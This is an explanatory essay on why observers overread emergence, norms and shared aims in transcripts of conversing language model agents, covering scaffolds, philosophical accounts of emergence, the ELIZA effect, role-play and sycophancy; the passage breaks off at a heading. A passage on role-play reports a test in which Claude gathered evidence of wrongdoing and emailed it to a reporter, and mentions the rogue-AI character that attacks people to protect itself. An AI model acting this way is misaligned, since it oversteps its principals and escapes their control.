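# Why observers overread emergence in multi-agent language model transcripts

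## What it means to say that agents' text shows emergence

A language model agent is a language model run in a loop by software that gives it instructions, a memory and some means of acting, such as posting to a website. Developers let such agents write to one another in research simulations, in work teams and on public platforms, and the software keeps a transcript of what each agent wrote. People who read these transcripts often report that the agents have made rules, formed a culture or taken up a common aim. They call this emergence, meaning roughly that the group has produced something nobody put there. Whether a transcript shows emergence depends on how the text was produced and on what exactly the reader is claiming.

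In an invented example, an agent named Pell writes on a message board for agents that it checked the archive before answering, and proposes that nobody on the board should reply without citing a source. An agent named Oriel answers, "Agreed. No source, no reply. I'll hold the others to it." It looks as though two parties have made a rule and one has volunteered to enforce it.

### Where the words come from

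Pell runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model keeps no memory between calls. Whatever makes Pell seem like someone with a past comes from the scaffold, the software and files around the model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the code part of the scaffold the harness. The harness builds the prompt, calls the model, processes the answer, runs any tools and repeats the cycle.

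Suppose Pell runs on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold whose documentation describes most of the steps. Pell's owner first chooses a model. The model can later change without any sign on the board, because OpenClaw can fall back to another configured model when a provider withdraws the default.

The system prompt comes next. It is standing text that the model receives before any message. OpenClaw assembles much of it from plain text files that the owner can edit. One holds operating instructions, another holds "persona, boundaries, tone", and others cover the agent's name, its tools and the owner's profile. For the persona file, OpenClaw recommends rules such as "have a take" and "call out bad ideas early", and warns that "maintain professionalism at all times" produces mush. An owner who followed this advice would have partly determined Pell's proposal before Pell received any message.

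Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page from a research group at Northeastern University, describes agents that keep daily logs and move the important parts into a long-term memory file, which they read in later sessions. They can also rewrite their own persona and instructions. So some of what shapes Pell this week may be text that Pell's model wrote last week, and a group could change its members this way. But the owner can edit the same files, and nobody reading the board can tell whether the owner or the agent made a change.

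The model runs only when a message or a timer calls it. The timer is called the "heartbeat", and in the Bau Lab's set-up it goes off about every 30 minutes. A post at three in the morning that looks spontaneous may have been triggered only by the timer. Somebody chose the timer's interval, and usually somebody also wrote instructions for what the agent should do when it goes off. *When Agents Talk* (2026) studies Moltbook, a social network whose accounts belong to AI agents. It lists a heartbeat file, along with the persona and memory files, as the places where people set an agent's beliefs, posting rules and habits of engagement.

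Oriel's prompt also includes incoming messages. Oriel's scaffold fetches Pell's post and places it in the prompt, and this is the only point at which one agent directly affects the other. Messages from Oriel's owner can enter the prompt too. In one mode, OpenClaw inserts them into a run already under way, just before the next call to the model. The owner could write "back Pell up on this" and the board would show only Oriel's agreement. The platform's designers also influence the prompt, because they decide which posts an agent can see.

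Finally, the model returns text, and the scaffold turns part of it into an action, in this case a post, which the board stores. The fuller session record is in files on the machine that runs the agent, where most readers will never look. Someone would have to find the search in that record to confirm Pell's remark about having checked the archive.

The evidence so far suggests that these inputs matter a good deal. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a closed world of fifty agents and swapped files between them. Giving an agent another agent's persona prompt moved its measured behaviour about 60% of the way towards the donor's, and swapping accumulated memories moved it slightly further. Outside the laboratory, owners do supply such inputs. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and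 colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 owners of Moltbook agents. They found that 53% had supplied material of their own, 45% had given the agent a persona, and 50 of the 53 had changed the set-up in some way. The researchers had picked agents whose writing stood out from their peers', so these shares may be higher than for the platform as a whole. They also note that Moltbook does not record whether a person drafted or edited a post.

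### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers call something "emergent" if it depends on its parts yet has some independence from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* gives the example of a tornado, which consists only of its material constituents, though a person can understand tornadoes rather well without knowing any particle physics. Philosophers disagree about how independent emergent things are.

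Strong emergence is the most demanding kind. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the level below. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, finds the idea "uncomfortably like magic" and doubts that any working science needs it.

Weak emergence is the more modest idea of a large-scale pattern that arises from local interaction. More precisely, Bedau calls a state of a whole system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules governing the parts, the starting conditions and any outside influences, but only by simulating the system step by step. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive when exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives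 only with two or three living neighbours. None of the rules involves movement, yet the grid produces "gliders", clusters of five cells that travel one square diagonally every four steps. Bedau knew of no way to find out whether another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows forever except to let it run.

Disputes about agent transcripts concern the weak sense of emergence. The model's parameters, the prompts, the messages and the random draws that select each word together determine every line on the board, so explaining Oriel's "Agreed" requires no new law of nature. Randomness does not prevent a derivation, because Bedau counts chance events among the outside influences.

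But Bedau's test is too easy to pass when applied to language models. In practice, the way to find out what a model will write is to run it, so a lone agent talking to itself would qualify as readily as a society of agents. Chalmers's version of weak emergence has a different weakness, which is that it varies with the observer. He equates weak emergence with what is unexpected given the lower-level rules, and remarks that "emergence is a psychological property", since it depends partly on what an observer finds interesting and hard to deduce. By that standard, a stranger to the board will find more emergence in it than the person who wrote Pell's persona file. Bedau tries to keep the observer out by making emergence depend on whether a shorter derivation exists, regardless of whether anybody knows of one. But *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the objection, from the philosopher Jessica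 Wilson among others, that his notion concerns only what observers can know.

In a group of agents, emergence means a pattern that comes from interaction among the members and that no designer, prompt or single member put there. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), which is about the abilities of single models, describes a related idea from complexity science, that an emergent property lets an observer replace a lot of detail with a few variables. If the rule "replies on this board carry sources" predicted what agents did next as well as a full reading of every prompt and memory file, that would be a reason to take the rule seriously as a fact about the group.

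### A ladder of claims

"The agents agreed on a rule" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the next. The claims below apply these meanings to Pell and Oriel, in order of how much support they need, from least to most.

1. The text mentions a rule. Two agents wrote about citing sources.
2. Behaviour is regular. Replies on the board do carry sources, week after week.
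3. Interaction caused the regularity. With the messages between agents removed, fewer replies would carry sources.
4. Members treat the rule as binding. They expect one another to cite, and they object when somebody does not.
5. The group does something its members could not. It catches errors that the same agents would miss if they worked separately at equal cost.
6. The group pursues an aim. The agents steer together towards, say, an accurate archive, and find another route when something blocks them.

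The invented exchange is on the lowest rung because it shows only that a rule was proposed and endorsed in words. It includes no later behaviour to inspect and no comparison with agents that never exchanged messages. No one has yet broken the rule, so Oriel's promise to hold the others to it is only a statement about enforcement, though it sounds like the fourth rung.

Showing that a behaviour is regular takes repeated observation, over weeks and preferably over several runs, where a run is one complete execution of an experiment from a fresh start. Alisch and colleagues complain that most published findings about simulated agent societies come from a single run. They ran their own world ten times from identical starting conditions. In every run, the agents talked widely at first and then settled into a few lasting pairs. Some of the same pairs recurred across runs more often than expected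 by chance, even after allowing for how sociable each agent was. This is good evidence of a repeatable pattern, but it applies only narrowly. When the team changed the model or the set of personas, particular pairs no longer recurred more often than chance once sociability was taken into account.

The fact that a pattern is repeatable does not show what causes it. In the economist Thomas Schelling's classic model of housing, households that move only when too few neighbours belong to their own group can turn a mixed neighbourhood into a segregated one. Other local rules can produce a similar map, so the rule cannot be identified from the map alone. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, therefore added one behavioural rule at a time to simulated worlds and compared each result with a matched world that lacked the rule. In a simulation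 of cooperation spreading from partner to partner, some effects appeared in the first period, before any agent had observed a partner, so the sentence stating the rule had changed the agents' behaviour before contagion could play any part. On Pell's board, the equivalent finding would be that newcomers cite sources in their first reply, before reading anyone else's.

Calling a regularity a binding rule involves a claim about expectations. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, argue that the same cooperation can come from shared expectations, strategy or plain imitation, and that these causes cannot be distinguished from behaviour alone. Twelve agents, in groups of four, played a game in which each could put up to ten units into a common pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent what contribution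 it considered typical and what contribution it considered acceptable. Over twenty rounds, the answers to both questions converged, but the agents agreed more closely about what others did than about what they ought to do. The researchers acknowledge that the answers went back into the agents' later prompts and that adding the questions raised contributions by between 0.6 and 1.4 units, depending on the model, so the questions may have helped create a norm.

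Claims this strong have already been made about Moltbook. *MoltNet* (2026), an analysis of 148,000 agents there, concludes that agents converge on the interaction norms of their communities and enforce them through verbal objection. Objections are relevant evidence, but a language model can write one when no norm is in force, so much depends on whether the objections change what agents do next. Lai and colleagues cite an early study of the same platform, which concluded that the population did not settle into shared norms.

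The two highest rungs concern the group as a unit. Claiming that a group does what its members could not requires a comparison with those members working alone. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, offers a formal test for whether a set of agents is more than a collection. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats emergent capabilities and emergent goals separately, which is sensible because a group may become very capable without having goals. The report's example from simpler machines is a swarm of termite-inspired robots that build large structures without central coordination. According to the report, there were no known cases of collective agency among agents built on language models as of February 2025.

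The robots also show that the ladder ranks claims by the evidence they need, and that a claim on a high rung can be true of a group even when some claims on lower rungs are not. The robots don't need to state a rule in words. Similarly, agents could cite sources for months without anyone proposing it, and a reader who searched the transcript for talk of rules would miss the regularity.

### Rival explanations

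What Pell and Oriel wrote could have several explanations other than the two of them making a rule together. The reader may see an agreement between two minds where there are only two fluent sentences. The model may be reproducing a pattern from its training text, which is full of people proposing rules and other people saying "agreed". Van Duijn and colleagues warn of a "thin line between emergence and retrieval" when agents converge on a norm. A hidden person may have dictated either post or nudged the agent that wrote it. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) traces most of the viral Moltbook phenomena it examined to accounts with signs of human involvement. Somebody may have picked this exchange over ten thousand others in which one agent proposed a rule and the rest ignored it. The designers may have caused the outcome by putting a line about citing sources in every agent's instructions. Or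 the exchange may have happened by chance in one run and would not happen in the next nine.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and the agents may also have influenced one another. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, argue that what a model brings from training and what it meets in the group have to be studied jointly, because each shapes the effect of the other. Oriel's training may have made some kind of agreement likely, while Pell's post determined what Oriel agreed to. If the other agents then began citing sources because of that exchange, the board would have a convention that arose in the ordinary way, through interaction, and a sceptic who considered only the training data would have missed it.

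## Why readers see minds and groups in text

People credited computer programs with understanding long before language models existed. The standard example is ELIZA, a program for typed conversation that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. Its method is simple enough to work through by hand, so it is fairly easy to separate what the program contributed from what its users contributed.

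### How ELIZA worked

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explains the method with the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The program scans the sentence for keywords, finds "you", and tries the patterns listed under that keyword. One pattern is (0 YOU 0 ME), where each 0 stands for any number of words. The sentence fits, so the program splits it into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The pattern's reply rule is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), where 3 stands for the third piece. The program therefore replies "What makes you think I hate you", and the rule would work equally well with a made-up verb in place of "hate".

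Some keywords outrank others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" outranks "I", and ELIZA can reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". If it finds no keyword, it types something like "Please go on" or returns to an earlier remark. At the end of the best-known ELIZA conversation, the user types only "Bullies", and ELIZA replies by asking whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. ELIZA had stored the sentence about the boyfriend because it contained the word "my", and brought it back when "Bullies" matched no keyword, yet the reply reads like a therapist's insight. The lost source code turned up in 2021, and *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* (Shrager, 2021) reports that a counter cycling from 1 to 4 determines when a stored remark comes back.

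ELIZA's rules were in a separate file, the script, and other people could write new ones. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) argue that this design was much more sophisticated than ELIZA's reputation suggests. Still, nothing in the program represented what a sentence was about.

The famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly rephrases the patient's statements as questions. Weizenbaum chose this role because such a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a purpose in asking. Weizenbaum points out that this assumption comes from the patient, who also attributes background knowledge and insight to the therapist.

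### What the ELIZA effect rests on

The "ELIZA effect" is the tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling because its text reads as if it had them. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, described it in 1995 as a readiness to "read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols". The original evidence is thin. In 1966 Weizenbaum wrote that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but he didn't say how many, or how anyone had tried to convince them.

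The story that made the effect famous came later. Berry and Ciston (2024) reproduce both of Weizenbaum's tellings, from 1967 and 1976. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months and knew it was a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and asked him to leave the room. By 1976 he had concluded that short exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", but the story doesn't support so strong a claim. She might have wanted to type about her private life without her boss watching, whatever she thought of the program, and nobody recorded what she thought of it.

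The famous conversation is also an unreliable record. Berry and Ciston compare the printed version with an archive copy from March 1965. In the archive copy, the user says "He's right. I am unhappy" and hopes to get along with her father. In the 1966 paper, she says "It's true" and the parent is her mother. *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* concludes that the published exchange was almost certainly constructed, or at least greatly cleaned up. Programmers have since restored the original ELIZA and used it to reproduce the printed dialogue almost exactly. The program would therefore probably have typed the replies as printed, and the cleanup was probably done to the user's lines.

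Weizenbaum proposed making ELIZA gradually worse to find out when people stop believing in it. He also proposed studying what people come to believe about the machine when they know they are typing to one. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he built the program as a platform for such research but never carried it out.

In the late 1950s the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had ten students ask a "counsellor" in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The answers were random, but the students made sense of them anyway, and some reported that they saw at a glance what the counsellor had in mind. The study was small and had no comparison group that received real advice. But since the answers contained no advice, any advice the students found must have come from the students themselves.

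Experiments with computers have had more mixed results. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people rated a computer more kindly when it asked for the rating itself than when a different computer asked, as though they were being polite to it. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA Theory No Longer Applies to Desktop Computers*, repeated the original study and found no such effect. She suggests that people treat machines this way only while the technology is new.

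*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) tested ELIZA alongside GPT-4.5, a language model from early 2025. Judges typed for five minutes to a person and a program side by side, then said which was the person. They picked ELIZA 23% of the time and GPT-4.5, when its prompt gave it a persona, 73% of the time. The 23% may overstate how human ELIZA seemed, since some judges in an earlier test by the same researchers took it for a person because it seemed too bad to be a modern AI. Mistaking a program for a person also differs from crediting a known program with understanding, as the secretary supposedly did.

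People do fill in meaning, though we don't know how strongly ELIZA's first users did so. "Delusional" seems the wrong word for this. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* argues that the illusion depends on ordinary interpretation, the same process people use to understand one another, and that people usually correct their mistakes easily when it matters.

### When two programs talk

Unlike an ELIZA user, who wrote half of the conversation, someone reading Pell and Oriel's exchange wrote none of it. An experiment on the early internet gives some idea of how that difference matters.

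PARRY, a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, simulated a patient with paranoia. It was more complex internally than ELIZA and included numerical "emotion variables" that an operator could choose to display. On 18 September 1972, PARRY, running at Stanford, exchanged messages with a version of DOCTOR at the company BBN that was a rewrite of Weizenbaum's program. *PARRY Encounters the DOCTOR* (Cerf, 1973) reproduces the whole session, with a human onlooker's comments inserted. *PARRY Parries Again* (Shrager, 2026) describes an April 2026 rerun that paired PARRY with the original ELIZA, with a person copying each message across by hand.

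The 1972 transcript soon becomes incoherent. PARRY types "I went to the races" six times. DOCTOR produces "Do you wish that you did get I?" and "Suppose you repeat myself is getting ridiculous". When PARRY says DOCTOR has a one-track mind, DOCTOR asks why PARRY thinks so, and PARRY replies that it used to go to the track every week. The onlooker finds all this funny and, after one of the returns to the races, jokingly calls PARRY the "most persistent and patient paranoid I have ever encountered", which still describes the program as a character.

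Colby's own tests of PARRY came out very differently. He posted transcripts of interviews to psychiatrists, some with real patients and some with PARRY, and asked which were which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. Computer scientists did no better, with 32 right out of 67. These readers were outsiders too, so being outside the conversation can't be what exposed PARRY in the session with DOCTOR. The likelier reason is the partner. Colby's interviewers were psychiatrists, who could ask questions that fitted PARRY's last answer and drop a subject that was going nowhere. DOCTOR could do neither, so nobody was there to rescue the conversation. (The readers also expected odd answers from a paranoid patient, which must have helped.)

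Like Colby's interviewers, a language model can pick up the other party's point, ask a question that fits and smooth over a misunderstanding. Two modern agents with no human taking part can therefore produce a transcript as coherent as a psychiatrist's interview, without the broken sentences that showed that PARRY and DOCTOR were programs.

### Moving shapes

People see minds even in moving shapes. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with an opening flap. They showed it to 34 students and asked them to write down what happened. One student described it almost entirely in terms of geometry, while the rest described living beings, mostly people, in a story with fights, chases and a house with a door.

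The other 33 were only partly mistaken. Heider and Simmel had planned the movements, so there was a purpose behind them, but the students attributed it to the triangles instead of the film-makers. A reader who finds Pell principled may be making the same kind of mistake if Pell's owner wrote the principles into its persona file.

Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres (1999), in *The Perceived Intentionality of Groups*, asked whether the effect extends to groups. They remade the film, replacing each shape with a cluster of small shapes that moved together, and made control films in which the clusters did not move in the same structured way. In the version that best encouraged viewers to see intentions, people described the groups as being as purposeful as single objects. So an observer can see one purpose in many separate things if they move in the right way.

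Other psychologists have asked what makes a collection of individuals look like a unit. Lickel, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *Varieties of Groups and the Perception of Group Entitativity*, had people rate forty kinds of group, from families to people waiting at a bus stop. The best predictor of whether raters saw a group as a real unit was how much they thought its members interacted. Ip, Chiu and Wan (2006), in *Birds of a Feather and Birds Flocking Together*, found that people expect individuals who look alike to share traits, and individuals who act in concert to share goals.

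Agent transcripts readily supply all of these cues. A thread of replies looks like interaction whether or not any reply changes what another agent does. Agents that run on the same model tend to write alike. Agents with similar instructions and timers set to the same intervals will act in similar ways at the same time, even if none has any information about the others. Observers who reacted to Moltbook as a society had many such cues, even before they considered what the posts said.

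People may also mean less than they seem to when they talk about a group's aims. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008), in *Intuitions about Consciousness*, found that people are comfortable saying that a company believes or intends something, but find it odd to say that it feels joy or depression. Someone who writes that "the agents want an accurate archive" may mean no more than someone who writes that a bank wants new customers. In that case the writer hasn't overread the transcript, but someone who repeats the sentence might take it more literally.

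### When people are most likely to do it

*On Seeing Human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) presents a theory of three factors that strengthen or weaken anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to nonhuman things.

The first factor, called elicited agent knowledge, is how readily something brings to mind what a reader knows about people. People know far more about being human than about being anything else, so they use that knowledge whenever something resembles a person. Fluent first-person text is a very strong trigger for this.

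Their second factor is effectance motivation, the wish to explain and predict events. Waytz and colleagues later found that people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more inclined to describe them as having minds. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* quotes a 1962 article by Weizenbaum about a game-playing program, in which he passes on the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's suggestion that an activity looks intelligent to observers who can't follow how it works, and that they feel a little fooled when they find out. A board with a hundred agents is hard to follow, especially since outsiders can't read the agents' prompts.

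The last factor is sociality motivation, the wish for company. Epley and colleagues found that lonelier people described gadgets in more human terms. This motivation probably matters less for someone reading conversations between others than for someone confiding in a chatbot. So the theory doesn't clearly predict that watching a group of agents will produce more anthropomorphism than talking to a single agent.

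It also does not establish whether a given attribution is wrong. People apply the same knowledge of minds to one another, with the same wish to predict, and they are often right.

### Looking for a leader

The errors described so far make people see too much. Mitchel Resnick's *Turtles, Termites, and Traffic Jams* (1994) describes a habit that can make them see too little, which he calls the "centralized mindset". People who see a pattern tend to assume that a leader organised it, or that something already in the surroundings set it off.

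Two of the school students Resnick worked with simulated traffic in StarLogo, a programming language for controlling large numbers of simple objects. Each car slowed down if another was close ahead and otherwise sped up. The students added a radar trap, and a jam formed behind it, as they expected. When they removed the trap, jams still formed because the cars had started at uneven distances. The jams drifted backwards while every car in them was moving forwards. Resnick's evidence comes from case studies, so it shows that people can have the habit of looking for a single cause behind a group pattern, but gives little indication of how common that habit is.

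An observer with this habit who noticed that every reply on Pell's board cited sources would look for a leader. They would suspect Pell first, since it made the proposal, and then a hidden person. Either guess could be right, and suspicion of a hidden person was often reasonable on Moltbook. But if the agents had picked up the practice from one another, with no one in charge, the observer would miss a real case of emergence.

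The same habit may help to explain press accounts of a "hive mind". These accounts replace the leader with a single mind that does the same job, although a pattern such as a traffic jam can form without either.

### What people attribute to language models

Recent studies of language models report less dramatic reactions than the ELIZA stories. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 200 adults in the United States in April 2026. Of these, 63.5% agreed that current AI agents have social intelligence, and only two people rejected the idea that an AI could have it. But agreement that agents "act with purpose and follow their own intentions" averaged 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5, the lowest of the eight items, and people split almost evenly between agreeing, disagreeing and neither.

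The correlations also suggest that most of these people were judging what agents do in conversation, without assuming much about what lies behind it. Their ratings of social intelligence correlated most strongly with their ratings of how well agents recognise and respond to emotion (0.64), and least strongly with their ratings of purpose and intention (0.37). The survey began with a definition of social intelligence, which may have influenced the answers. It also measured opinions about AI in general, and people may react quite differently to a particular agent that has just written something striking.

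*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) measured 14 kinds of human-like behaviour in models' replies. In a study with 1,101 people who chatted with a model, these measurements predicted how human-like the users found it. So the developers and owners who shape a model's text can make it seem more or less human-like.

Purpose is harder to judge from text. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 adults chat for a month with "Day", a companion the researchers built on a language model, for about 75 hours in all. One participant said, "It has a mind of its own." Participants saw more intention in Day when it kept pressing them on one subject. When it said it was bored and changed the subject, they felt it was deliberately taking over. They didn't know that the researchers had given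 Day a strategy for each conversation. When they learned this, some felt more in control, and others were disenchanted at having seen the "puppet strings".

The participants who suspected an agenda were therefore right that there was one, but like Heider and Simmel's students, they attributed it to the wrong source. The study had 22 participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how often this happens. It does show that a reader can be wrong about a program's mind and still notice something true about how somebody set it up.

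All of these studies examined how people interact with a chatbot or how they view AI in general. None had people read a conversation between agents. In the shape experiments, people watched groups, but the groups didn't use language. Applying findings from one-to-one chat to groups of agents that people only observe is therefore an extrapolation, and there are reasons to expect either a weaker or a stronger effect.

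The tendency to see a mind in text might be weaker in onlookers than in participants, because onlookers have no feelings invested and aren't busy keeping the conversation going, or it might be stronger, because they can't ask questions. Weizenbaum thought the real test of understanding was whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they hear, and that carrying on a conversation proved little. A person talking to a chatbot can apply that test themselves, but a person reading a finished transcript depends on one of the agents having applied it. It would help to give readers real threads mixed with threads whose replies come from unrelated conversations, and see whether they find as much agreement and common purpose in both.

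### When talk of beliefs and aims is justified

A reasonable reply is that describing a system by its beliefs and aims often works. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance. We can predict what a system will do from its physics, from what it was designed to do, or by treating it as a rational agent and asking what it would do given its beliefs and desires. A person can predict a chess program's next move far better by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win than by studying the voltages in its chips.

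Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, notes that one could in principle build a chess-playing computer in the Game of Life, the same grid of cells that Bedau used for weak emergence. An observer could predict the computer's behavior by calculating every cell at every step, an enormous task, or could treat it as a chess player and guess its next move in seconds, with an occasional mistake. Dennett thinks that an observer who takes the second approach has found a real pattern, and that to have beliefs is to be predictable in this way.

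Ned Block (1981) does not accept that last step. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible stretch of conversation and looks up the right one. One could predict its replies from beliefs and desires as easily as a person's, yet Block thinks it obvious that the machine has no intelligence. This disagreement is about what beliefs are, and one can use the stance for prediction without settling it.

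The intentional stance is useful only when it predicts something that a simpler description doesn't. Dennett's example of an empty use is a lectern that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The description fits perfectly but predicts nothing that the lectern's weight doesn't. The stance is only slightly more useful for ELIZA. "It wants to know about my family" predicts that typing "mother" will bring a question about the family, but the keyword list predicts that too, along with ELIZA's response to a nonsense verb. Colby designed PARRY to be suspicious, and someone who treated it as suspicious could have foreseen "I don't confide in strangers", but not six trips to the races.

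For Pell, the persona file and the instructions take the place of the keyword list. Suppose a reader says that Pell cares about accuracy. That description should predict what Pell does in situations the files don't cover, and the reader should make the prediction beforehand, since almost any post fits some aim in hindsight. If Pell's archive search broke and Pell found another way to check its facts before replying, the description would be useful.

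The board has to meet the same standard separately from its agents. Assuming that each agent values accuracy might predict what it does, even if the board as a whole does nothing to keep its archive accurate. Conversely, careless agents might keep errors down by habitually contradicting one another.

Successful prediction also wouldn't show where an aim came from, because it would work just as well if the owners had written the aim into every persona file.

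## Why model-written dialogue resembles a society

If the owners of Pell and Oriel had left every persona file blank, the two agents might still have written much the same exchange. A language model learns from text in which people run forums, take minutes, draft rules and tell stories about machines that band together, so it can produce "veto", "commit" or "our community" before it receives any message from another agent. Some of a thread's resemblance to a society comes from this training and would appear regardless of which other agents took part.

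### Playing a part

The usual explanation goes back to *Role-Play with Large Language Models* by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023). A chatbot's text opens with a description of a character, such as a helpful assistant, and the model continues it with what that character would probably say. The model therefore plays the character, and the conversation can gradually extend or overwrite the original description. The characters it can play come from the training text, which includes novels, screenplays, interviews and newspaper articles. Shanahan and colleagues mention the rejected lover and the rogue AI that attacks people to protect itself. The conscientious forum member needed for Pell's board is less dramatic, but the training text probably contains many examples of that character too.

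The model does not settle on one character in advance. In a game of twenty questions, a person thinks of an object and sticks to it, while a model only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the other player gives up and has the model generate its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with the game so far. One could also regenerate the message in which Oriel promises to hold the others to the rule. If Oriel volunteers in some versions and not in others, the message on the board is one of several Oriel might have written, and a reader would be wrong to treat it as a settled commitment.

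Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, which are trained only to predict text, and said it was unclear how well the account fits models with further training, which most agents run on. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the account to these models in *The Persona Selection Model*, proposing that a model first learns to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Some odd results fit this proposal. *Story Imprinting* (2026) cites an experiment in which further training on archaic bird names moved a model towards the persona of someone from the nineteenth century. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity drifted away from the Assistant over the course of a conversation with a simulated user in distress.

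The purpose of the role-play account has changed over time. Shanahan and colleagues offered it to counter anthropomorphism, whereas Marks and colleagues recommend anthropomorphic reasoning as a way to understand the Assistant. The two positions are compatible if such reasoning is a case of Dennett's intentional stance.

Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, discuss the limits of the role-play account in the interview *Claude Finds God* (2025). Fish finds the account useful but thinks people can take it too far. If a character is stable and predicts both what a system writes and what it does, he thinks the character may itself be an agent in some way. Bowman says he can watch a model change during training from playing any character it is given to something more coherent. He also describes signs that a model is writing a story. In one test, Claude, Anthropic's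 model, gathered evidence of wrongdoing and emailed it to "investigative.reporter@protonmail.net". Bowman thinks the model knows this is no way to reach a reporter. Role-play therefore doesn't explain every worrying transcript, but details like that address are a reason to doubt that the agent would do the same outside a test.

### Why copies agree

Many groups of agents run on copies of a single model. The copies share weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and often have similar prompts, so they tend to produce similar text even when they don't communicate.

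*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) went further and reported that different models also give very similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think the evidence is weaker than it looks. The original study compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which would differ in any case. Schaeffer and colleagues instead paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs still passed the original study's similarity threshold. But same-request pairs in the original data passed it two to three times as often, so shared subject matter doesn't explain all of the similarity.

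They also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% of the answers used a river. Two agents that each had an 80.5% chance of mentioning a river would both do so about 65% of the time (0.805 × 0.805) without reading each other's answers. Two copies of one model would match at least that often on average, because they share the same tendency. If the two answers appeared one below the other on Pell's board, the second agent would seem to have borrowed the image from the first.

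Models also tend to endorse whatever the last speaker said, which researchers call sycophancy. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) defines sycophancy among debating agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the task.

Suppose Oriel and Pell run on the same model. Pell proposes that nobody should reply without a source, and Oriel answers "Agreed." If we rerun the exchange with Pell proposing that the board drop sources because they slow everyone down, and Oriel answers "Agreed, speed matters more here", then Pell's reasons made no difference in either case. We could also ask Oriel, before it has read anything, what rule the board needs. If it suggests citing sources, Pell had nothing to persuade it of. Pell has persuaded Oriel only if Oriel starts with a different view and changes it in response to a good argument but not a bad one.

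Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested teams of ten copies of a small model on hard mathematics and science questions. In the debates, each copy saw the others' answers and reasoning after the first round and could revise its own answer. For comparison, copies also revised alone or after receiving reasoning about unrelated problems. In the most extreme case, copies in a debate adopted the majority's answer 85.5% of the time, and adoption was already high when each copy saw only two others. Debate was no more accurate than revising alone, and sometimes less accurate. The messages clearly changed what the copies wrote, so the copies were interacting, but their agreement was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and stronger ones may behave differently.

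Some models agree less readily than others. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, with one told to support a statement and the other to oppose it. Another model scored each turn for agreement from 0 to 1. Two copies of Nemotron, a model from the chipmaker Nvidia, averaged 0.837 despite their opposite instructions, while two copies of Grok 4.1 averaged 0.123. A reader can therefore infer very little from quick agreement between two Nemotron agents, though the same agreement between two Grok agents would be more surprising.

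### Where long conversations end up

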